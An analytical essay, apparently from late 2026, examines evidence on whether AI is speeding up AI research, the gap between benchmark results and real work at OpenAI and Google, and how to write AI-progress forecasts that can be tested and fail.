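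People still direct the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly as an assistant, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

In informal polls in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. The answers are still compatible with progress being 1.6 times as fast, since by Greenblatt's rule of thumb, making engineers ten times as fast speeds up progress by only about 70%.

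Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if this code was as good as before, each researcher's output had more than doubled. To illustrate, suppose research output is the product of coding and other work, with coding raised to the power of one third. If coding increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^{1/3} = 2$.

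Others at METR disagreed with Kwa. His assumption about quality is also strong, since maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, according to METR's *Notes*.

Outsiders can check little of METR's assessment. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all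 of it might not have settled how large the speed-up was.

The number matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the hidden evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

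### The choice of baseline

The size of a speed-up depends on the earlier rate as much as on the current one. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, but warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow.

AI progress had already sped up once during that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted later ones. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Progress had sped up on the first three. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate.

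Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, in the middle of METR's baseline. Suppose the company progressed at a speed of 1 for the first 11 months and 2.5 ever since. Its average speed over the 19-month baseline would be about 1.6. The year after October 2025 would then look about 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, even though the company's speed had not changed since February. These numbers are invented, but they show how an earlier jump could account for part of a later ratio.

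Anthropic may also have been catching up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed three explanations other than acceleration for Claude Mythos Preview's unusually good results in the spring: they might be a fluke, Anthropic might have caught up after being behind on the ECI, or it might have made a one-time jump in training compute. METR's assessment has since weakened the fluke and compute explanations, but not the catch-up explanation. Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up.

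A company that is behind can copy methods others have proved to work, so the best score from any company is a better test of whether AI as a whole has sped up. That score rose 20 points, from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, compared with an earlier trend of 15.5 points a year. Progress was therefore 1.3 times as fast as before, or 1.1 times if changes to the scale account for three of the 20 points.

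These scores cover only public models, and unreleased ones may be further ahead than they were a year ago. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could still claim that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in speed afterwards. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule that out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9. It is a little worrying that a few recent models can move the estimate this much when nobody outside the company can test them.

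According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Their result is harder to reconcile with an 80% share for AI, unless they count the cost of running AI agents among the inputs.

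Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has therefore very probably sped up, and AI is probably one of the main reasons. The evidence that progress across the whole frontier has doubled in speed is much weaker.

### When faster research feeds on itself

If AI makes research faster, the research should produce better AI, which should make research faster still. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

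Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research work as the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives estimates that fit this: efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so companies have needed to double their effort for every doubling of efficiency. Now suppose that staff and compute stop growing, but that each doubling of efficiency improves AI enough to multiply research effort by $m$. If the first doubling takes $T_1$ months, the $n$th takes

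$$T_n = T_1\left(\frac{2}{m}\right)^{n-1}$$

months. Everything depends on whether $m$ is above or below 2.

| Research effort after each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 8 months | 11 | 14 | 25 | 77 |
| Twice as much | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| 2.5 times as much | 8 months | 6.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 27 |

In the first row, progress slows down even though AI helps a great deal. In the last row, progress keeps accelerating without new staff or compute, and in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into 40 months. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year depends on this kind of compounding acceleration.

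The economists and METR researchers converted the threshold into ECI points to estimate where AI companies stand. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points, so the threshold requires each point to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly that period Anthropic's staff went from little measurable benefit to a reported fourfold speed-up. This works out at 9% a point, or an $m$ of about 1.5, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true value even lower. But the return has been rising, and the researchers did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

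A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster while staff and compute keep growing. Suppose each gain in speed leads to a further gain half as large. The total is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2,$$

so progress settles at twice its old rate and stays there. In general the rate rises by a factor of $1/(1-k)$, where $k$ is the strength of the loop and 1 is the threshold. METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore about what a loop of half the necessary strength would eventually produce. It shows that AI is speeding up research, if METR is right, but not that the speed-up will keep growing.

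A loop can also cross the threshold and then weaken. If AI could improve only half of the computation used to train a model, even eliminating that half would just double efficiency. Efficiency would then stop rising until somebody, or a better AI, found a way to improve the rest. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

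Scarce compute for experiments would have a similar effect. METR saw no evidence that compute, data or algorithms would seriously bottleneck Anthropic over the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Two of the economics paper's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), listed many ways an acceleration might fade and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

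Companies clearly think using AI for research is worth the cost. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. At that rate of growth, an estimate of the loop's strength from the spring may already be out of date.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's argument starts from three charts. METR's chart shows the 80% time horizon rising from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A chart from the original *AI 2027* forecast projected that AI would be completing tasks of several months by now and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027.

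He compares these with data on how agents perform when researchers at AI companies give them their own work. OpenAI published success rates by task length in September and updated them in November, and Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and faulty tools caused some failures.

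| Compared with the 80% task length in real work | Ratio | Implied length |
|---|---|---|
| METR-style horizon estimated from the ECI, for OpenAI | 33 times | About 9 hours |
| METR-style horizon estimated from the ECI, for Google | 41 times | About 6 hours |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | More than 100 times | More than 27 hours, using OpenAI's figure |

Naam notes that neither METR nor the *AI 2027* team had data of this kind when they made their charts, and that both had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. He does not accuse them of dishonesty, but he thinks the gap is growing and is already much larger than the factor of up to ten they had expected.

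A large gap alone would not delay AI for long. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, closing a gap of a factor of 33 takes about 18 months, and a factor of 100 takes two years. Naam acknowledges this, so his claim about growth matters more. On the METR trend, OpenAI's 80% task length should have slightly more than doubled between June and October, but according to Naam it grew far more slowly.

How slow the growth looks depends heavily on the success rate. For each month, the table extends an S-shaped curve of the type METR uses through OpenAI's success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks.

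| OpenAI's own research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Two points give only a rough curve, and the task lengths at 80% success lie well outside the range it was fitted to. But the pattern would explain how Naam can see slow growth while OpenAI reports rapid improvement. Agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but hardly more reliable on short ones. At 50% success, task length doubled about every five months, slower than on METR's suite but still fast.

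The success rate that matters depends on how an agent is used. Someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised needs a success rate of 80% or much higher. A researcher who can check the result quickly may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, and METR found that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from this kind of assistance. Short 80% task lengths are strong evidence against full automation today, but only weak evidence against a 1.6-fold speed-up.

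Much of the 33-fold gap may come from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's lengths refer to its own experienced staff, dividing by those ratios reduces the gap to about two- to seven-fold. The same task can take a newcomer several hours and an expert half an hour, so an agent that completes it would get very different scores on the two scales.

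The success rates may understate how much agents have improved. People give harder work to an assistant that has proved itself, so the two-hour tasks of October may be more difficult than those of March. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend, and Google's data cover only one.

Still, these replies do not remove the gap. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, had allowed for it by halving METR's figures. At 50% success, GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours on METR's suite is about 18 times OpenAI's two hours and ten minutes, so his allowance was probably much too small and he overestimated how long a task AI could finish alone. He also underestimated how much AI would help. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected it to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

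### Tasks that are easy to check

METR and Naam can both be right because they measure different kinds of work. AI companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can mark every attempt quickly and correctly, as it can with a Lean proof or code that has good tests. Nobody can mark a research plan or advice that way, and it may take months to find out whether it was any good.

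Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. WeirdML, the fourth measure, had not sped up. Its tasks are also easy to score, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. So companies may need to train for a type of task as well as be able to check it. (WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect.)

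METR's November update shows the same contrast within one set of tests. Models could do week-long software tasks but could not design a useful AI evaluation.

METR's tasks also lack other difficulties of real work. As Witkin notes, METR acknowledged that few of them penalize a single mistake or require using a limited resource efficiently. METR's AECI-based estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is also biased towards checkable tasks, and METR acknowledged that this bias could exaggerate the real improvement.

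Even where results are easy to check, agents can run out of good ideas. In July METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the amount of spending at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that amount. Spending includes all costs, including salaries, compute for experiments and the cost of running the agent.

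METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. People spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

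Six models then started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while a human expert with $10,000 would have gained about 4%. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

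*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the low branches and leaves the rest to people. On this model, a company that starts using agents will see a burst of improvements followed by a slower period, unless better models arrive that can make the harder improvements. The NanoGPT results fit this prediction, but METR's estimates of human costs are very uncertain, the contest had already used up many easy ideas, and METR tested older models than the ones Anthropic was using in October.

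AI research contains both kinds of work. A program can measure within minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but finding out whether a new design works for the largest models may take an enormous training run. The feedback loop can run even if AI improves only at the work that improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore allows for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets better at algorithms, coding and mathematics ever faster while its usefulness in the rest of the economy grows slowly. OpenAI's figures make even that acceleration less likely in the short run, because they come from AI research and show agents failing at much of it.

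### Observations for 2027 and 2028

Two of the measures give clearly different predictions for the next year. The slow column continues the older ECI trend and the recent growth in OpenAI's 80% task length. The fast column assumes that the whole frontier advances at 1.9 times the old rate and that task lengths in real work grow as they do on METR's suite.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Late 2027 if slow | Late 2027 if fast |
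|---|---|---|---|
| Best public ECI score | 174 | About 190 | About 203 |
| OpenAI's 80% task length | About 16 minutes | About 25 minutes | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

By late 2028 the second measure would be at either about 40 minutes or about 27 hours, a difference far too large for measurement errors to explain. The comparison only works if OpenAI keeps publishing its figures and states how it times the tasks. It would be better still if OpenAI measured success on a fixed sample of work, so that harder assignments could not hide an improvement.

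A high ECI score with a task length still under an hour would support Naam's view that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. If the score and the task length both rose quickly, his main argument would fail. A constant doubling time on METR's suite would do little to settle the dispute, because both sides already accept that AI is improving fast on such tasks.

Observers need to watch the rate of progress for several years to tell a self-reinforcing loop from a single lasting speed-up. If the loop is below the threshold, Anthropic's progress would stay near its present pace while staff and compute keep growing, but a loop above it would push METR's ratio well beyond 2, to perhaps 3 or 4 by the end of 2027. A ratio that high would surprise most of the forecasters in METR's August 2025 survey, in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple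 by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts the opposite, a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been moving compute into reinforcement learning, and that the extra gains will end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their spending. The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which showed no sign of a slowdown yet. If growth slows in 2027 even though agents do more of the research, that will be good evidence that the recent speed-up was largely a one-time gain.

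METR could also repeat its assessment at a company that had less ground to make up, such as OpenAI or Google. If that company had sped up by a similar factor, catching up could not explain much of Anthropic's result. A ratio near 1 would suggest that catching up explained much of it.

The most direct evidence would be AI doing the research that people do now. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead research there by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That extrapolation will have failed if agents are still mainly assistants at the end of 2027. Naam's short task lengths will have been a poor guide to what AI could contribute to research if agents have by then made an important improvement to a frontier model's training on their own.

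## What the cases share, and how to write a slow forecast that can fail

The best-known forecasts of AI progress since 2020 differ as much in form as in the speed they predict, and their form has strongly affected what anyone could learn from the results.

| Forecast | Form | Quantity | Date | Judge | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | Distribution from a model | Year of transformative AI | Median around 2050 | None | Open, but its rate of algorithmic progress was far too low |
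| Barnett and Besiroglu | Bet at even odds | Seven events | 1 January 2026 | Detailed written rules | Lost, and conceded in 2023 |
| 2022 tournament | Probabilities | Test scores, Olympiad gold | By 2025 for the AI questions graded so far | The organisers | Too slow on all four |
| *AI 2027* | Scenario with numbers | Benchmarks, revenue, speed of AI research | Mid-2025 to the end of 2027 | Its authors | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace in August |
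| Anthropic | Statement without a probability | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | None | Open, with most intermediate signs late |
| Todd | Argument with a rough date | AGI or slower progress | Around 2030 | None | Open |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Theory without probabilities | Effects on the economy | Decades | None | Little evidence either way |
| Lunt | List without probabilities | More than 20 claims | End of 2027 | Himself | Mixed |
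| Marcus for 2025 | List in three confidence groups | 25 predictions | End of 2025 | Himself | 16 of 17 high-confidence predictions right, by his count |
| Marcus and Brundage | Bet at 10 to 1 | Ten tasks | End of 2027 | A panel | Open |
| Khoja and Ren | List of probabilities | More than 30 events | 2026 to 2060 | Written criteria for many events | Mostly open |
| Cotra for 2026 | Percentiles | Time horizon, ECI, revenue | End of 2026 | Mostly METR, Epoch AI and company figures | ECI above her median, time horizon near her 80th percentile |

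We can learn almost nothing from a correct forecast if it was easy to make, as with the easier predictions among the 16 out of 17 that Marcus got right. The errors in Barnett and Besiroglu's lost bet and Cotra's 2020 report were more informative, because both used specific numbers that let readers see where the mistakes were.

Fast forecasts differ in the same way. Anthropic gave no probability, so if powerful AI has not appeared by July 2027, nobody can say how surprised the company should be. *AI 2027* contained enough figures to show which parts of its scenario were on schedule and which were far behind.

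Who grades a forecast also matters. Marcus and his critic scored the same seven predictions for 2024 very differently. Lunt and the *AI 2027* team grade their own forecasts too. Readers can check most of Cotra's 2026 forecast against published figures, although she now works at METR, which produces one of those figures.

The most informative forecasts gave numbers that well-informed people disputed and that could be checked within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan may well be right about the economy, but they have given no figure for it that results from 2027 or 2028 could contradict.

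### How long two rates take to tell apart

A forecaster who says only that progress will be "slower" might mean half as fast or 1% slower, and testing those two claims takes very different amounts of evidence. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) can illustrate this because, according to Epoch AI, a change in its slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year.

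Suppose one forecaster expects the 14 points to continue and another expects less. The measured rise will not match either forecast exactly, so this example assumes a typical error, or noise, of 3 points. Epoch AI gives several leading models 90% ranges about three to five points wide, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.9 to 1.5 points. The larger figure also allows for chance variation in release dates and for changes to the scale.

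If the errors follow a bell curve and the result lands where the correct forecast put it, the odds in favour of that forecast are

$$\exp\left(\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

to 1, where $d$ is the gap between the two forecasts and $\sigma$ is the noise. The gap grows every year, and because the formula squares it, the odds rise slowly at first and then very fast.

| Slow forecast, against 14 points a year | Gap after one year | Typical odds after one year | Years until the odds reach 15 to 1 |
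|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points (the rate without reasoning models) | 8 points | 35 to 1 | Less than 1 |
| 7 points (half as fast) | 7 points | 15 to 1 | 1 |
| 10 points | 4 points | 2.4 to 1 | Almost 2 |
| 12 points | 2 points | 1.25 to 1 | 3.5 |
| 13 points | 1 point | 1.06 to 1 | 7 |

A single year of data can test the claim that progress will halve, though there is about a 12% chance that noise will make the wrong forecast look better. When the two forecasts are 13 and 14 points, that chance is 43%, so a year of data is little better than a coin toss for telling them apart.

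The waiting time is proportional to the noise, so an error of 1.5 points would cut the seven years to three and a half. The table also assumes that the noise stays the same however long anyone waits. That is reasonable for measurement error, but real progress also varies from year to year, and those variations add up. If all the noise came from these variations, it would grow with the square root of time, and telling 13 points from 14 would take about 49 years.

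Mild claims matter less. Someone who expected 14 points a year when the true rate was 13 would be off by seven points after seven years, or about six months of progress, and few decisions depend on a difference that small. The problem arises when a forecaster says "slower", lets readers imagine something like half speed, and then claims to have meant 13 points a year when challenged.

### Turning a vague claim into a forecast

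A forecast that AI will keep improving, but more slowly than enthusiasts think, can hardly fail, because the forecaster will always be able to find an enthusiast who predicted more progress than occurred.

They first decide which quantity to forecast. Clara could mean a lower rate of progress, later milestones, a ceiling or a delay in economic effects. She decides she means the rate at which the best models improve on tests, which she expects to be about half the recent rate. They choose to measure it by the rise in the highest ECI score during 2027. If she had meant that AI would struggle with real work, OpenAI's success rates on its own researchers' tasks would have been a better measure, as long as the company kept publishing them.

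Next they need rules for settling the question, and someone to apply them. Both ECI scores and the method behind them can change after publication. Barry (2026) describes one change of method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, and Tim H (2026) soon pointed out a weakness in the new version in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Clara and David therefore agree to take the scores for the end of 2026 and 2027 from the same version of the index, the one online on 15 January 2028. Only models the public can use will count. A third colleague will settle any dispute, and both promise to accept her decision.

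Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has a looser rule. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person who resolves the market may adjust them as seems appropriate. This is flexible, but traders have to guess what that person will do.

The market does have a useful format for the next step, stating a full distribution. It divides the possible scores into eight ranges, and at one point traders gave 28% to the range from 170 to 175, where the record now stands, and 8% to scores of 185 or more. Clara and David do the same for the rise during 2027:

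| Rise in the best ECI score | Clara | David | Odds if this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 for Clara |
| 5 to 10 points | 40% | 15% | 2.7 to 1 for Clara |
| 10 to 15 points | 20% | 30% | 1.5 to 1 for David |
| 15 to 20 points | 8% | 30% | 3.8 to 1 for David |
| Over 20 points | 2% | 20% | 10 to 1 for David |

Clara's median is 7.5 points and David's is 15, so the gap is about as large as in the "half as fast" example. But a typical result will favour whichever of them is right by only about 2 to 1. The earlier figure of 15 to 1 was for two forecasters who were certain of their rates and uncertain only about the noise. Clara and David are also unsure of the rates, as they should be, which makes each year's result less decisive.

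Forecasters who disagree can look for a measure or a date on which their forecasts differ more. METR's time horizon is one candidate because it grows so fast. At half today's rate it would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, and after a year the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 3.2. However, errors in the estimated human times could move a result by a factor of about 2.3. If that is the noise, the odds are only 2.6 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 for the ECI. METR's measure would do better if METR kept the same tasks all year, because much of the error would then cancel out.

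A reading at the end of 2027 alone could mislead, because Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the earlier trend, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. A line rising 14 points a year from 154 in November 2025 reaches 168 a year later and 182 the year after that. If the record merely returned to that line, it would rise by eight points in 2027, and Clara would seem to be right although the long-run rate had not changed. Clara and David therefore add a second reading at the end of 2028. By then the record would have risen about 15 points at Clara's rate, about 22 if it had returned to the old line, and about 30 at David's rate.

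They also need a plan in case models outgrow the measure. Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and the index depends on a steady supply of new ones. Without them, it becomes less precise as scores approach 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates, using a simplified model, that a score of 50% on the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4. If the noise in the "half as fast" example rose from 3 points to 4, the odds after a year would be under 5 to 1 instead of 15 to 1.

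Clara and David agree to switch to METR's time horizon if the best model scores above 90% on all but three of the index's benchmarks, and they write down a second set of ranges for the time horizon now. If METR can give only a lower limit, they will score each forecast on the total probability placed above that limit. They will cancel the question only if both organisations stop publishing, because cancelling whenever a test becomes too easy would favour Clara.

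They choose the logarithmic scoring rule, so neither gives any range a probability of zero. If the ECI rises by 12 points, Clara's penalty is 1.61 nats and David's is 1.20.

Finally, each of them writes down what would change their mind. In his late-2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that if by June 2026 AI was making research engineers three times as fast and usually completing tasks several weeks long, he would give full automation of AI research by early 2027 a chance of about 20% and move his median for it to around mid-2029. If AI still wasn't seriously speeding up engineers near the end of 2026, he would move his dates later. He also wrote that one failed forecast made at 50% should not change anyone's view very much.

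Clara's median date for the full automation of AI research is 2045. Odds of 2 to 1 should shift it only a little, so she promises a large revision, to 2035 or earlier, if the ECI rises by more than 15 points in both 2027 and 2028. David's median is 2030, and he promises to move it at least three years later if the ECI rises by less than five points in 2027. Both promises are in writing, so explaining away a bad result would mean breaking one.

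Clara can then write in her column that there is a 70% chance that the best public ECI score will rise by less than 10 points in 2027, about two thirds of the recent rate. Readers will be able to check in January 2028 whether it did.

### When companies slow down on purpose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company may extend the delay and that its smaller research projects are continuing.

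If companies or governments slow AI down and it then arrives late, a slow forecast is right about the date but untested as a claim about the technology. A government that wants to know when to have its laws ready cares only about the date. But Lunt and Kokotajlo disagreed about what language models can become, and they would learn nothing about that from a deliberate delay.

The delay at Anthropic is far too short to excuse a failed forecast. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of this delay and of the waiting periods Amodei also proposed, during which a company would be barred from using its newest model to develop more capable ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's takeoff model to estimate how much such a period would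 delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days |

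The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the model behind these estimates somewhat understates the effect of late pretraining. But at 14 ECI points a year, a three-day delay amounts to about 0.1 points, and a six-week delay would amount to only 1.6, about half the assumed noise. The estimate also makes it harder for the AI Futures Project to blame late pretraining if its forecast dates turn out too early.

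Release decisions can matter more. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. At the trend rate, scores rise almost five points in four months, so the best public score could trail the best existing model's by that much if no competitor had anything as good. David accepted a rule that counts only public models, so his percentages have to allow for such delays.

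A forecaster who cares about the technology may want a clause that cancels the forecast if AI progress is deliberately slowed, but such a clause is easy to abuse. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing in October. Companies nearly always have some model on hold, so a proponent with a loose clause could blame caution for every missed date.

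The clause should therefore depend on a public act and set a minimum size. For example, it might apply only if a law or a signed agreement stopped the largest training runs in the United States for at least six months. A shortage of money should not trigger it, because forecasts of a slowdown around 2030 predict such a shortage, and its arrival should count in their favour.

Splitting the forecast into parts avoids cancelling everything. Suppose a proponent gives a 30% chance that governments impose a slowdown of that size before the end of 2028. She puts the chance of fully automated AI research by then at 60% without the slowdown and 20% with it. Her overall forecast is

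$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 48\%.$$

The 60% is scored only if governments impose no slowdown. The 30% and the 48% are scored either way, so she can't avoid being graded.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that a forecast of danger may persuade people to prevent it. Forecasters could instead predict what would happen if nobody took precautions, but that prediction can't be tested once somebody does. This could well happen with fast AI forecasts, because Lifland and his colleagues, who publish some of the best-known ones, want AI research to pause as soon as possible. If it does, a sceptic will be able to say truthfully that their dates were wrong, but that won't show whether AI could have met them without the pause.

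### Invented precision and missing measures

Numbers like Clara's 30% are judgements, which many people dismiss as made up, and a table makes them look more solid than they are. But small errors in them make little difference to a forecast's score. If the true chance of an event is 40% and a forecaster says 45%, the expected logarithmic penalty rises by about 0.005 nats. If the true chance is 10% and the forecaster says 1%, it rises by 0.14, nearly 30 times as much. Rounding to the nearest 5% therefore does little harm in the middle of the scale, and forecasters should concentrate on deciding whether an unlikely event has a 10% or a 1% chance.

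A more serious problem is that forecasters may not consider the possibility that occurs. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of language models, whose rise even people who had spent years thinking about AI failed to predict. No scoring rule can fix this omission, though including a range for "something else" helps a little. The essay warns against replacing probabilities with scenarios in response, because a scenario's author may assume even more firmly that they know what form events will take.

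Forecasters also tend to choose what they can measure, which favours the easily graded tasks on which AI has improved fastest. A sceptic who thinks AI lacks judgement or original ideas has good reason to doubt that the ECI measures what matters. Even measures of automation can mislead. Portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls, so a survey of how many musicians' tasks machines had taken over would have missed the change.

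The essay's remedy is to ask several overlapping questions about a vague concept and combine the answers into an index. For original ideas, the questions could include whether experts who don't know the source prefer AI's research proposals to those of doctoral students, and how often a company funds the AI's proposals. Human judges make this slower and more expensive than a benchmark. Some claims will still be untestable, and the people who make them can say that they are giving an opinion that no result is likely to settle.

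### Very wide ranges and what to do with them

A forecaster can also avoid the risk of being proved wrong by spreading probability over many years. Someone who thinks a superhuman coder is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2027 to 2100 gives each year about 1.4%. Ten years without one would barely count against this forecast, which gave that outcome 86%, and nobody can fault the forecast until one arrives. An arrival in 2030 would favour a rival who had given that year 15% by 11 to 1.

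Forecasts for the next year or two make this kind of vagueness harder. Someone who has no idea whether AI will automate research in 2029 or 2069 may still be able to say roughly where the ECI will be next December. If their ranges for next year are also so wide that no result could surprise them, they aren't really disagreeing with anyone.

For distant milestones, though, wide ranges are usually right. People who know the evidence equally well still disagree by decades, so a forecaster with a three-year range has to believe that most of them are badly mistaken. Some prominent forecasters already give wide ranges, such as Lifland, whose range for the Automated Coder spans 43 years. But a reader who remembers only his median of 2030 will start calling the forecast wrong in 2031, even though he had said a much longer wait was quite possible.

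Governments have to prepare for early dates even when those dates are less likely than not. Early dates may deserve more attention than their probability alone suggests, because everyone would be least prepared if the milestone came early. But work that takes ten years can still be worth starting. A minister can't wait for forecasters to agree, since they may not do so until the milestone is very close, and wide uncertainty doesn't justify picking whichever date suits the budget.

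Anna and Ben, the two imaginary forecasters, have the same median of 2032, but the widths of their ranges can matter a lot when they choose what to work on. Suppose each has to choose between a one-year safety project and a ten-year one. Either project is useless if the milestone arrives before it is finished. Otherwise the short one is worth 1 and the long one is worth 4. Anna, whose range runs from 2028 to 2050, might think there is a 60% chance that the milestone will arrive before the end of 2036. For her the long project is worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, compared with a little under 1 for the short one. Ben is 90% sure that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2035, so for him the long project is worth at most 0.4.

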